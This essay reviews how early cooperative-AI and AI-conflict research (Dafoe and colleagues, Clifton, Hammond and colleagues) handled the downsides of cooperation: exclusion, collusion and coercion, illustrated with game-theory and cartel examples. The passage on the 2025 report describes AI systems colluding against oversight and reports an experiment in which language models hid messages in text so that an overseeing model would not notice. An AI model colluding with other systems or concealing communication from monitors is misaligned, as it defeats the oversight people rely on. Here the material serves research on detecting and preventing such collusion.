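# How early research on cooperation and conflict among AI systems treated the downsides of cooperation, 2019–2021

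## The two research programmes and the terms they used

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people and organisations they act for, can reach results that benefit them all. The field got its name and much of its vocabulary from a paper that eight researchers finished in December 2020. About a year earlier, a separate group had published a research agenda on how powerful AI systems might threaten and fight one another, and how to prevent it.

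Cooperation can also do harm. Firms that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense, and an agent that has learned to make its promises believable can use the same skill to make threats believable. Researchers in both groups knew this but handled it differently, and much of the difference came from how each group had defined cooperation, or a failure of it, before considering the harms.

### Authors and dates

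The agenda on conflict came out first, as a series of posts that began in December 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. According to the preface, the introduction and the section on strategy would appear on Sunday, 15 December, and further posts would follow every other day. On the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the series is credited to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit. The LessWrong preface now names the Center on Long-Term Risk instead, though early replies underneath still refer to the foundation. Its author also later replaced the definition of "s-risk", a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, which the organisation exists to reduce, so the present wording is not exactly that of 2019.

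The complete web version of *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is dated January 2020 and lists one author, Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Polaris Research Institute. Clifton (2020) says he developed several sections from writings by Lukas Gloor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, so it is fair to read the agenda as a group's view. The agenda is about "transformative" AI, Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

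*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives August 2019 as the date of its first draft, four months before the conflict agenda began to appear. On 4 June 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and their colleagues started circulating a statement of aims to possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The statement, published on 1 September 2020, already listed "exclusion, collusion, and coercion" as downsides to study. The final paper is dated 15 December 2020. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His seven co-authors (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Larson also worked at the University of Waterloo.

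Given how early one text was drafted and the other posted, neither looks like a response to the other. Dafoe and colleagues mention a recent agenda from the AI safety community, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, that deals partly with cooperation, but they do not cite Clifton. Clifton cites Dafoe's 2018 agenda on AI governance as overlapping with his own interests, along with experiments on cooperation by Leibo and by Hughes. His bibliography also includes a 2018 paper that Graepel wrote with Tobias Baumann, who originated one of the main proposals against threats in Clifton's agenda. The two groups were reading some of the same work but writing for different audiences. Clifton's group wrote mainly for people in AI safety and strategy, and secondarily for academics, while Dafoe's wrote for AI researchers in general, especially those in machine learning.

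### The games behind the vocabulary

Both documents rely on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Dafoe and colleagues sort these situations by how far the parties' interests coincide. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's, while under pure conflicting interest, as in chess, one agent's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive situations fall between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly clash.

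Cooperation is possible except under pure conflict, which Dafoe and colleagues argue is rare. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to team up, if only against the remaining one. The count of games is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 144 types may not be equally common in practice. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world. They note that AI research had put much of its effort into contests such as Go and two-player poker. In a rough keyword count, they found that work on conflicting interests received about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per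 cent in economics papers.

Problems arise in the mixed-motive case, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Clifton gives these payoffs, with Player 1's number first in each cell. One can read them as years in prison with a minus sign, so 0 is best.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

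If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and Player 2 can reason the same way, so both defect and get −2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

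Both players would prefer −1 each. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party is better off and none is worse off. Moving from mutual defection to the cell where Player 1 alone defects is not, because Player 1 gains two but Player 2 loses one. The total rises from −4 to −3, but under the Pareto standard one party's gain cannot offset another's loss.

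Clifton calls the general pattern a social dilemma and defines it by four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed (T − R), fear (P − S) or both are above zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma greed and fear both equal 1, so a player has reason to defect both to exploit the other and to avoid being exploited.

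His two other examples each isolate one of these motives. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector 2. Greed is therefore negative. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the only obstacle to it is the fear that the other player will not cooperate. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other, the only motive to defect is greed. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash gives each −10. (With these numbers, 2R and T + S are both 0, so Chicken does not strictly meet the condition 2R > T + S, a small slip on Clifton's part.) Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, which gives two equilibria and no obvious way to choose between them. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. With Clifton's payoffs,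 each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred meetings even though neither makes a mistake.

### Cooperation and cooperation failure

Dafoe and colleagues define problems of cooperation as those in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". In a footnote, they define cooperation more precisely as a set of actions that is better for the parties, in the Pareto sense, than some other set they might have ended up with. Cooperation therefore requires that a worse outcome was possible. They wanted a precise term, and they say that for any given situation and set of agents the problem is "relatively well defined and unambiguous".

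The definition counts only members of the "set of agents", so whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement depends on who is in the set. Suppose the two players in the table above are shops, and "cooperate" means "keep the price high". Mutual cooperation is still a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, worth 1 to each shop. Suppose it also leaves their customers worse off by 5, a loss the table doesn't include. Once the set includes the customers as a third party, the same agreement is no longer a Pareto improvement.

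Dafoe and colleagues use the phrase "cooperating set" for those who share in the gains from cooperation, and they treat harm to everyone else as a possible downside of the field of cooperative AI. They also distinguish the perspective of an individual who wants to cooperate well from that of a planner who looks after the welfare of a whole population. The planner's perspective includes people outside the cooperating set, such as shoppers, if the planner considers them part of the population.

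Clifton starts instead with cooperation failures, by which he means "potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies" in interactions among actors equipped with transformative AI. He lists destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The actors may be AI agents with goals of their own, or people with narrow but powerful AI tools.

Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to show in what sense war is inefficient. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*. If they fight, the first can expect *pd* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If they instead award the territory by a single run of a simulator they both trust, in which the first country wins with probability *p*, they can expect *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*. With a territory worth 10, a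 70 per cent chance for the first country and a war cost of 2, fighting yields 5 and 1 on average, and the simulator yields 7 and 3. Both countries are better off, without having to split the territory. Clifton gives two reasons why countries do not settle wars this way. They may be unable to bind themselves to the result, and each may have private information about its own strength that it has reason to misstate.

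Up to this point the two vocabularies describe the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues count avoiding joint losses as a cooperative opportunity, just like achieving joint gains, so averting a war is a success under either definition. The two differ in how they classify coercion, which means getting something from another by threats or force. *Open Problems* treats coercion as separate from cooperation, a related skill that cooperation research might improve by accident. Clifton includes it in what the research should prevent. A technique that made threats more effective would therefore be a side effect to manage under the first definition, but would defeat the purpose of the work under Clifton's.

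However, coercion does not fit entirely under "inefficiency". Clifton includes it because carrying out a threat is wasteful. It harms the target, takes effort, and may expose the threatener to retaliation or legal action. This reasoning covers threats that fail. When a threat works, the target gives in and the threat is not carried out. The target ends up worse off and the threatener better off, and such a transfer is not inefficient by the Pareto standard. Clifton's list includes coercion without separating the two cases.

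Like the definition it is often contrasted with, his definition also measures waste only among the parties to the interaction. Neither counts any waste when two AI systems quickly and peacefully agree to divide up what belongs to a third party.

### Why "Cooperative AI"

Dafoe and colleagues considered calling the new field "multi-agent AI", "game theory" or "strategic interaction", among other labels, but rejected these because they "don't communicate the social goal of the research". They preferred a name that states an aim, as "safety" and "fairness" do for other lines of AI research, and they point out that "artificial intelligence" named a machine that did not exist when AI research began. They describe the new field as a bet on the value of conversations between researchers who would not otherwise talk to each other.

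This is in some tension with their wish for a precise term. "Cooperative" is praise in everyday speech, and they chose the word partly for its social promise. But their definition is neutral about everyone outside the set, so the two shops count as cooperating. The paper needs a separate discussion of downsides largely because the word implies benefits that the definition doesn't guarantee.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

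Funding followed within months. On 4 May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity for research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. On its *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* page, GovAI credits the paper with having led to the foundation. GovAI is Dafoe's former institute and so has an interest in the claim, but the dates are consistent with it. The foundation now attributes the same $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, this is the same donor under a new name, and an earlier version of the entry gives Polaris Ventures as the name in between. Clifton's second affiliation in 2020 also had "Polaris" in its name, which suggests a connection but does not establish one.

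While it was being set up, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed five prospective trustees: Dafoe, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. None of them was named as a contributor to the conflict agenda. Dafoe and colleagues had thanked Horvitz and Hadfield, among others, for comments on their paper.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was closer to the conflict programme. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, it went to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Vincent Conitzer, to develop game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The foundation gave $500,000 and the Center on Emerging Risk Research gave a further $3 million. Clifton's agenda cites a 2019 paper on decision theory by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, one of the four people whose writings went into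 the agenda.

The Charity Commission lists Clifton as a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation from 6 June 2025, on a board that Hadfield chairs and that includes Dafoe.

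## Exclusion, collusion and coercion in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

Dafoe and colleagues spend about sixteen pages on how to build cooperative skill and roughly three on the harm it might do. They see three ways this harm could arise. Cooperation can hurt people who have no part in it. Work on cooperative skill can make agents better at coercion as a side effect. And cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, so it may be hard to develop one without the others. They argue from examples and general reasoning, without experiments of their own.

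### Cooperation that hurts outsiders

Better cooperation should, by definition, benefit those who cooperate, but it can harm people outside the group, which Dafoe and colleagues call exclusion. In their examples, cryptocurrencies, the dark web and its reputation systems help criminals cooperate, and groups engage in "rent seeking", working to move wealth from the rest of society to themselves without producing any more of it. Buyers or sellers in an auction collude to set prices in their favor. A country that becomes more united can become a greater risk to its rivals.

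The criminal example is awkward for the field, because Dafoe and colleagues recommend research on much the same tools elsewhere in the paper. They describe a good reputation as a kind of collateral, since strangers can trust a trader who would lose it by cheating. They also see promise in "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, because these let parties bind themselves without a central authority. A drug dealer can't take a customer to court, so he has even more use for such tools than an honest trader, and there is no central authority that could refuse to enforce his deals.

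National unity is different because it can harm a rival without theft or ill will, by shifting relative power. If that counts as exclusion, then so does the loss a firm suffers when two competitors team up and make a better product. So exclusion alone can't be a reason to stop cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues seem to accept this, because they leave open when gains in cooperative skill are good or bad for society on balance, and how a social planner could encourage the beneficial ones.

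"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" uses "collusion" for cooperation that undermines competition from which society benefits. Competition motivates effort, brings out private information and directs resources to their best uses. Societies therefore forbid students to share answers in an exam, firms to coordinate their prices, journal reviewers to ask authors for money and policymakers to ask for personal payments. Payments to policymakers don't always fit the definition. An official who sells an undeserved permit is cooperating with the buyer at the public's expense, but charging for a permit that the applicant was entitled to anyway is closer to extortion.

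Collusion also overlaps with exclusion. Dafoe and colleagues put the auction ring under exclusion, though it is a textbook case of collusion, and every colluding group harms someone outside it. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Bringing the outsiders into the agreement can often resolve exclusion, whereas the usual remedy for collusion is to prevent the parties from agreeing at all.

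That answer is harder to apply when software sets the prices, because there may be no meeting to forbid. Dafoe and colleagues cite research in economics and law, including simulated pricing experiments, which suggests that firms using AI to set prices may end up colluding without explicit communication.

### A cartel in numbers

A made-up market illustrates who gains and who loses when firms collude. Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − P units at price P, and each unit costs 20 to make. If the firms compete hard, they drive the price down to 20 and sell 80 units at no profit. If they set the price together, their joint profit is (P − 20)(100 − P), which is zero at prices of 20 and 100 and highest halfway between, at 60. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is (100 − P)²/2.

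| | Price | Units sold | Firms' profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| **Mild collusion** | 30 | 70 | 700 | 2,450 | 3,150 |
| **Full cartel** | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

The full cartel gains 1,600, consumers lose 2,400 and society loses the difference, 800. The loss comes from 40 units the firms no longer sell, which would have cost 20 each to make and for which buyers would have paid between 20 and 60. Like the two shops in the earlier example, the firms have cooperated by the paper's definition.

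The middle row shows why a test of net social benefit can miss the main complaint. When the firms raise the price to 30, consumers lose 750, but the total falls by only 50 because nearly all of the consumers' loss goes to the firms. A planner adding up gains and losses would hardly notice the change unless they also cared who ends up with the money.

Suppose the consumers could join the bargain and pay the firms 2,000 to bring the price back from 60 to 20. The firms would have 2,000 instead of 1,600, and the consumers would keep 1,200 instead of 800. Relative to the cartel price, this is ideal cooperation, because both sides gain. But relative to the competitive price, the consumers have paid 2,000 to remove a problem the firms created, which looks a lot like protection money. Whether a deal counts as a joint gain depends on the starting point chosen, and coercion raises the same difficulty.

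### Coercive skill as a by-product

Dafoe and colleagues object to coercion, the use of threats or force to get something from another, because it can move wealth to whoever is better at coercing and exposes society to threats and violence. Cooperation at least benefits those taking part, which coercion may not do.

The overview of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" gives deception as an example of a coercive capability, but deception doesn't fit the definition. A bluff is a deceptive threat, but a swindler who sells a worthless painting threatens nobody. In practice, the paper uses "coercion" for a wider range of ways to get the better of someone. It goes through the four skills it proposes as the basis of the field and describes a harmful use of each.

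To reach a good agreement, an agent has to understand what the other party wants, believes and can do. A negotiator who learns that the other side cares most about speed can offer speed in return for a lower price, but a blackmailer could use the same knowledge to threaten delays. Dafoe and colleagues note that Machiavelli and Sun Tzu both advised studying an adversary's capabilities and intentions while disguising one's own.

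Understanding can also damage cooperation without coercion. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times and both know it. In the tenth round neither has any future goodwill to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires each player to know that the other knows, and so on through about as many levels as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

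These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that advances in cooperative competence benefit the cooperators by definition. The claim still holds if a skill counts as cooperative only where it produces a joint gain. But then no skill is cooperative in itself, and researchers who train agents to model one another can't know in advance whether they are training cooperation.

When agents' interests partly conflict, each has a reason to mislead the others and to worry about being misled. To cooperate, an agent must learn to send messages that others accept as honest, and to tell honest messages from dishonest ones. Liars need the first ability just as much, while the second mostly protects listeners, so the dangers of better communication depend on which ability improves faster.

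Dafoe and colleagues present conditional commitment as a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If Player 1 can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Player 2 does, Player 2 gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it cooperates.

The same power can also let Player 1 take most of the gain from cooperation. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Player 1 binds itself to defect if Player 2 defects, and to cooperate only 60 per cent of the time if Player 2 cooperates. Player 2 now expects −1.8 from cooperating, slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection, so it cooperates. Player 1 expects −0.6. Both do better than under mutual defection, which makes this cooperation by the paper's definition, but Player 1 has gained 1.4 and Player 2 only 0.2. If Player 1 could also threaten something worse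 than mutual defection, it could push Player 2 below −2, which would be coercion in the ordinary sense.

The ability to make believable promises can also make threats more effective. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A victim who doubts this has little reason to pay. It would be hard to design a commitment device that helped honest traders but not this hacker.

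Research on designing institutions for cooperation may also help someone promote obedience or make an institution serve a narrow group. Dafoe and colleagues say little more than this, but their discussion of institutional design gives a reason to worry. They suggest that people could state what an institution should achieve and let an AI system work out the rules, though the rules might then be less simple and interpretable. Members who can't understand how the rules work will also find it harder to notice that the rules favour someone.

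The four examples make it plausible that cooperative and coercive skills overlap, but they don't show how large the overlap is or whether an agent trained in one would pick up the other.

### Cooperation that relies on force and rivalry

The discussion of the third problem, coercion, begins with punishment, which Dafoe and colleagues say is often critical for sustaining cooperation. They give the legal contract as a prominent example, since each party agrees to be punished if it breaks its word. With the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a fine of 2 for defecting is enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defection now yields −2 instead of 0, while cooperation yields −1. Against a defector, defection yields −4 and cooperation −3. Both players therefore cooperate, and neither pays the fine.

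Coercive power can also be good in the right hands. Most people want parents to be able to hold back a child who runs towards a road, and many think a working state needs a monopoly of violence over the groups within it. Dafoe and colleagues add elsewhere that domestic order depends on leaders being able to make credible promises, and that liberal states use constitutions to do this. So a state needs both enough force to make others keep their agreements and a way to bind itself.

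These examples differ in who has consented. The parties to a contract agree to the penalty, a child agrees to nothing, and citizens consent only in part. The paper's definition of coercion ignores consent. Dafoe and colleagues explain what is wrong with coercion by referring to "(undeserved)" transfers and "(illegitimate)" uses of force. The two bracketed words distinguish a court from an extortionist, but the theory of joint gains doesn't explain how to apply them.

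Dafoe and colleagues call competition between groups one of the greatest drivers of cooperative competence. They think it plausible that such competition drove the major steps in biological and cultural evolution, in which smaller units combined into larger ones. Competition also helps agents learn, because each side's progress sets the other a slightly harder task. Training AI agents in teams that compete with other teams may therefore make them better at cooperating, but it would probably also make them better at competing and coercing.

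Agents that have only practised cooperating against an opposing team might also learn to help only their own side. They would have had no occasion to consider anyone outside it, so this training could lead back to exclusion. The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but it doesn't show that rivalry is necessary, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose in advance what their agents practise.

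### From the workshop statement to the *Nature* commentary

The workshop statement listed exclusion, collusion and coercion as harms. The workshop's page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *NeurIPS 2020* (2020), has the same list and a submission deadline of 2 October, so researchers who submitted papers could see all three. In the abstract of the December paper, Dafoe and colleagues mention only exclusion and coercion.

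"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" leaves the word "collusion" out of its abstract and introduction, but the omission means little. Section 5.1 is titled "Exclusion and Collusion" and discusses price fixing at some length, and an appendix reprints the workshop statement. The authors had most likely come to treat collusion and exclusion together and used "exclusion" to refer to both. Still, someone who read only the abstract would learn that cooperation can leave people out or turn into coercion, and might not think of cartels.

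The next version, a four-page commentary by Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel, appeared in *Nature* in May 2021 and reached a much larger audience. The Cheriton School of Computer Science, Larson's department at Waterloo, summarised it in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The summary warns about too little cooperative skill, because AI systems that deal poorly with people could disrupt personal and social relationships "in disastrous ways". It also reports the commentators' view that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. It does not mention exclusion, collusion or coercion.

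Rohin Shah's independent summary of the commentary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, doesn't mention exclusion, collusion or coercion either. It divides the subject into cooperation among AI systems, between AI systems and people, and among people with AI's help. Shah worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In a separate opinion following the summary, he agreed that progress on all three would make the world better in expectation, and linked to "some arguments against".

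Both summaries leave out the downsides, which suggests that the commentary gives them little prominence, if it mentions them at all. Shah wrote for readers who look for risks and would probably have reported a substantial discussion of the downsides.

### Collusion in the 2025 classification

Hammond and his co-authors brought the two research programmes together in a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2025. Clifton was one of the organisers, Hughes and Leibo were major contributors, and Larson and Hadfield were advisers, though the report carries a notice that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Hammond and colleagues wrote mainly about the risks of multi-agent systems and hardly discussed the benefits.

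Failures among AI agents can be classified by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, as when two cars follow different rules about which way to pull over for an ambulance. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose interests partly differ. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want.

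Asking what people want solves a problem that the cartel example exposes. Two firms that compete at a price of 20 earn nothing, though they could share 1,600 by agreeing on a price of 60. If we consider only the firms, competition is a failure that the cartel fixes. Dafoe and colleagues can reach the right verdict by taking the planner's view and counting the customers. Hammond and colleagues reach it earlier, because they start by classifying a market as a place where the agents should compete.

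Hammond and colleagues also define collusion much more broadly than price fixing. Colluding parties usually have a selfish reason to compete and gain by overcoming it. The broader definition includes agents that never had a reason to compete, because their interests complement one another, but whose joint goal people don't share. Hammond and colleagues add that it may be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program, that existing law may not cover collusion among AI systems, and that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may break down when machines communicate in ways unlike ours.

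The wider definition matters for safety research because some methods of controlling AI depend on systems not cooperating, as when one model checks another's work. It also links collusion to the by-product argument, which Dafoe and colleagues had applied only to coercion. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which one language model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 per cent and Mixtral 8x7B 16 per cent, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and they did much better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are now old. The researchers had also told them to hide the message, so the experiment doesn't show that they were inclined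 to do so. Still, it provides evidence, which the 2020 discussion lacked, that a capacity for secret cooperation can come with general skill in language.

Hammond and colleagues say that, in contrast to earlier agendas on cooperative AI, they also discuss undesirable cooperation. The 2020 paper has a section on it too, so the contrast is accurate only as a description of emphasis. Collusion gets a few paragraphs in the 2020 paper, while Hammond and colleagues treat it as one of three main failure modes and give it its own research directions on detection and prevention. They also warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals rather than their abilities.

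Coercion moved in the opposite direction. Hammond and colleagues list "coercion and extortion" under conflict, alongside social dilemmas and military escalation, which is close to where Clifton had put it. Their classification has the same weakness as his. They define conflict by the Pareto standard, so a threat that succeeds immediately may not count as conflict, even though extortion is one of their leading examples of it.

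The second category from 2020 reappears in another form. Hammond and colleagues list seven "risk factors" that can produce more than one kind of failure. They describe the power to make credible commitments as "dual-use" because it can help agents reach deals that would benefit them all but also lets them make credible threats.

Exclusion has no separate heading in the new scheme. Some of it falls under collusion, which is usually defined to include harm to a third party, but whether it does depends largely on whose wishes determine that cooperation is unwanted. Hammond and colleagues write of settings where "we do not want agents cooperating", and in the case of a cartel, nearly everyone outside it can agree on who "we" are. But if two countries' AI systems worked together against a third country, the third would see collusion where the other two saw cooperation.

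## The argument that widely shared cooperative skill does more good than harm

Dafoe and colleagues argue that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill will tend to do more good than harm, even though cooperation can also lead to exclusion, collusion and coercion. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial".

The hypothesis doesn't cover small increases, or skill that only a few people acquire. "Tend to" allows for exceptions, and "on net" allows for some people being worse off. "Broadly" appears twice because both the skill and the benefit have to be widespread. Dafoe and colleagues don't specify how large or how broad an increase must be. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders could say that any increase with bad results was too small or too narrow. Dafoe and colleagues offer the hypothesis as a baseline for further work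 and support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history. They don't mention it in the abstract or the conclusion.

### Direct gains and harm to outsiders

Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so Dafoe and colleagues treat any harm to outsiders as a side effect, or "second-order" effect. They argue that if many people become better at cooperating, the direct gains will often outweigh the side effects overall. They add that the strength of this argument depends on the social context and the kind of skill, and they regard this as an important open question.

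"Second-order" effects here are indirect, but not necessarily small. In the cartel example, the firms gained 1,600 and their customers lost 2,400. The argument therefore holds only if there is some reason to expect that such cases are uncommon or that they even out.

The best reason to expect widely shared cooperative skill to be broadly beneficial may be that people take turns at being outsiders. Suppose that in a society of 1,000 people, each new agreement benefits 600 of them by 10 and harms the other 400 by 5. If membership changes at random with each agreement, everyone can expect to gain 4 per agreement, or 400 after a hundred agreements. If the same 400 people are always left out, each of them loses 500 while each insider gains 1,000. The total gain is 400,000 in both cases, so cooperation is beneficial "on net" either way, but it is broadly beneficial only in the first. The hypothesis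 claims broad benefit, but the argument from direct gains addresses only the total.

Improving everyone's cooperative skill equally can help some groups before it helps others. Suppose two firms could each gain 800 by fixing prices, at a cost of 2.40 to each of their 1,000 customers. If organising costs each participant 1,000, nobody does it. If better means of communication and commitment reduce that cost to 5, the firms form a cartel, but no customer would pay 5 to save 2.40. If the cost falls to 0.50, the customers could spend 500 in total on a campaign for a law against price fixing and recover 2,400, provided they could stop one another from leaving the work to somebody else.

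So the word "large" is somewhat justified. A modest increase in skill, shared equally, hurts the customers, but a larger one protects them. Even so, they end up with 2,700, less than the 3,200 they had before anyone could organise. The example is harsh because price fixing and the campaign against it are the only things in it worth cooperating on. In a real economy, the same skills would also help people trade and build things together.

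Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on what "broadly distributed" means. If it means that everyone affected by an agreement takes part in it, there are no outsiders to harm, and the hypothesis is true almost by definition. If it means only that everyone has the skill, small groups with a lot at stake may still use it more easily than large groups with little at stake. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduces a version of the board game Diplomacy for testing language models, uses a demanding standard. It aims to make skilled play depend more on abilities that promote cooperation among all the players than on other abilities. An alliance of three players against the other four would not meet this standard.

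Unequal power can also undermine cooperation among agents that are otherwise able to cooperate. In the experiments in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of language models drew on a shared resource, some as equals and some with one agent in power over the rest. Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent in the mildest of three unequal settings and by 87.3 per cent in the most extreme, while efficiency fell by 19.9 and 61.4 per cent. The dominant agents generally took more than their subordinates and earned disproportionately more, though there were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash, which overused the resource by only 8.3 per cent as a ruler. The experiments varied power, not cooperative skill, and simulated agents are weak evidence about human societies. Still, the same models did worse when power was uneven, so a widespread ability to cooperate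 may not be enough to sustain cooperation.

### Whether gains in coercive skill cancel out

In the other theoretical argument, Dafoe and colleagues concede that research on cooperation may unavoidably make agents better at coercion too. They hope that gains in coercive skill will largely cancel, as when two chess players train equally hard and neither pulls ahead. Gains in cooperative skill add up instead, and may even reinforce one another. Anyone who wants to make deals benefits from partners who are good at making and keeping them, and so has a reason to help others learn, while nobody has a similar reason to teach a rival to make better threats.

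Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that gains in coercive ability cancel out best when coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another. If two farmers each get better at burning the other's crops, the balance between them stays the same but they both lose more crops. Dafoe and colleagues still think destructive abilities will often cancel out too, because each side's ability to retaliate deters the other.

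Even a struggle over a transfer has costs, however, because both sides spend resources trying to win it. Economists model this as a Tullock contest, in which one side spends x, the other spends y, and the first wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The number r measures how strongly the odds respond to spending. A side that spends twice as much as the other wins 67 per cent of the time when r is 1 and 80 per cent when r is 2. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use a similar formula for wars, lawsuits and lobbying, and treat the exponent as the "decisiveness" of the effort.

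The first side expects to gain 100xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit adds one unit to its expected winnings. When both sides spend x, the next unit adds 25r/x, so each side spends 25r. This holds for r up to 2.

| r | Each side's spending | Each side's chance of winning | Each side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| **1.5** | 37.5 | 50% | 12.5 |
| **2** | 50 | 50% | 0 |

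Doubling r from 1 to 2 leaves the odds even but cuts each side's net gain from 25 to nothing. The numbers are only an illustration of how equal gains in coercive ability can leave the odds unchanged while both sides use up more resources. The losses grow with more contestants. Under the general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), three contestants with r at 1 have a net gain of about 11 each, so together they use up two thirds of the prize. With r at 1.5, their net gain is nothing.

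Coercive skill could plausibly affect a contest in either of two ways, and the chess analogy holds for only one of them. If training makes every unit of spending twice as effective for both sides, 2x and 2y replace x and y in the formula, the twos cancel, and each side still spends 25. In that case Dafoe and colleagues are right. If training instead makes the contest more decisive, so that a small lead counts for more, both sides have to spend more to keep up.

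The result also depends on the formula. Under the one in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), spending rises with competitive pressure only up to a point and then falls, so more intense rivalry doesn't always increase waste. But greater decisiveness can change who comes out ahead when the sides are unequal. Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have more reason to put resources into the fight. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. If everyone's coercive skill improved equally and contests became more decisive as a result, the rich could gain at the expense of the poor.

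Equal growth can also favour attackers over defenders. Dafoe had worked on this problem before "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" appeared. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled a search for software flaws in which the attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. If each side finds one, the attacker holds an expected 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. This rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Equal increases help the attacker at first and the defender later, so large increases look safer than moderate ones here as well, though a society would have to pass through the moderate levels, where attackers benefit most, to reach the safer ones.

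Dafoe and colleagues give nuclear weapons as their main example of destructive abilities cancelling each other out. They say that the world has not seen more destruction since these weapons arrived, because leaders who have them have been much less aggressive towards one another. Large wars have indeed become less frequent. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counted 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen.

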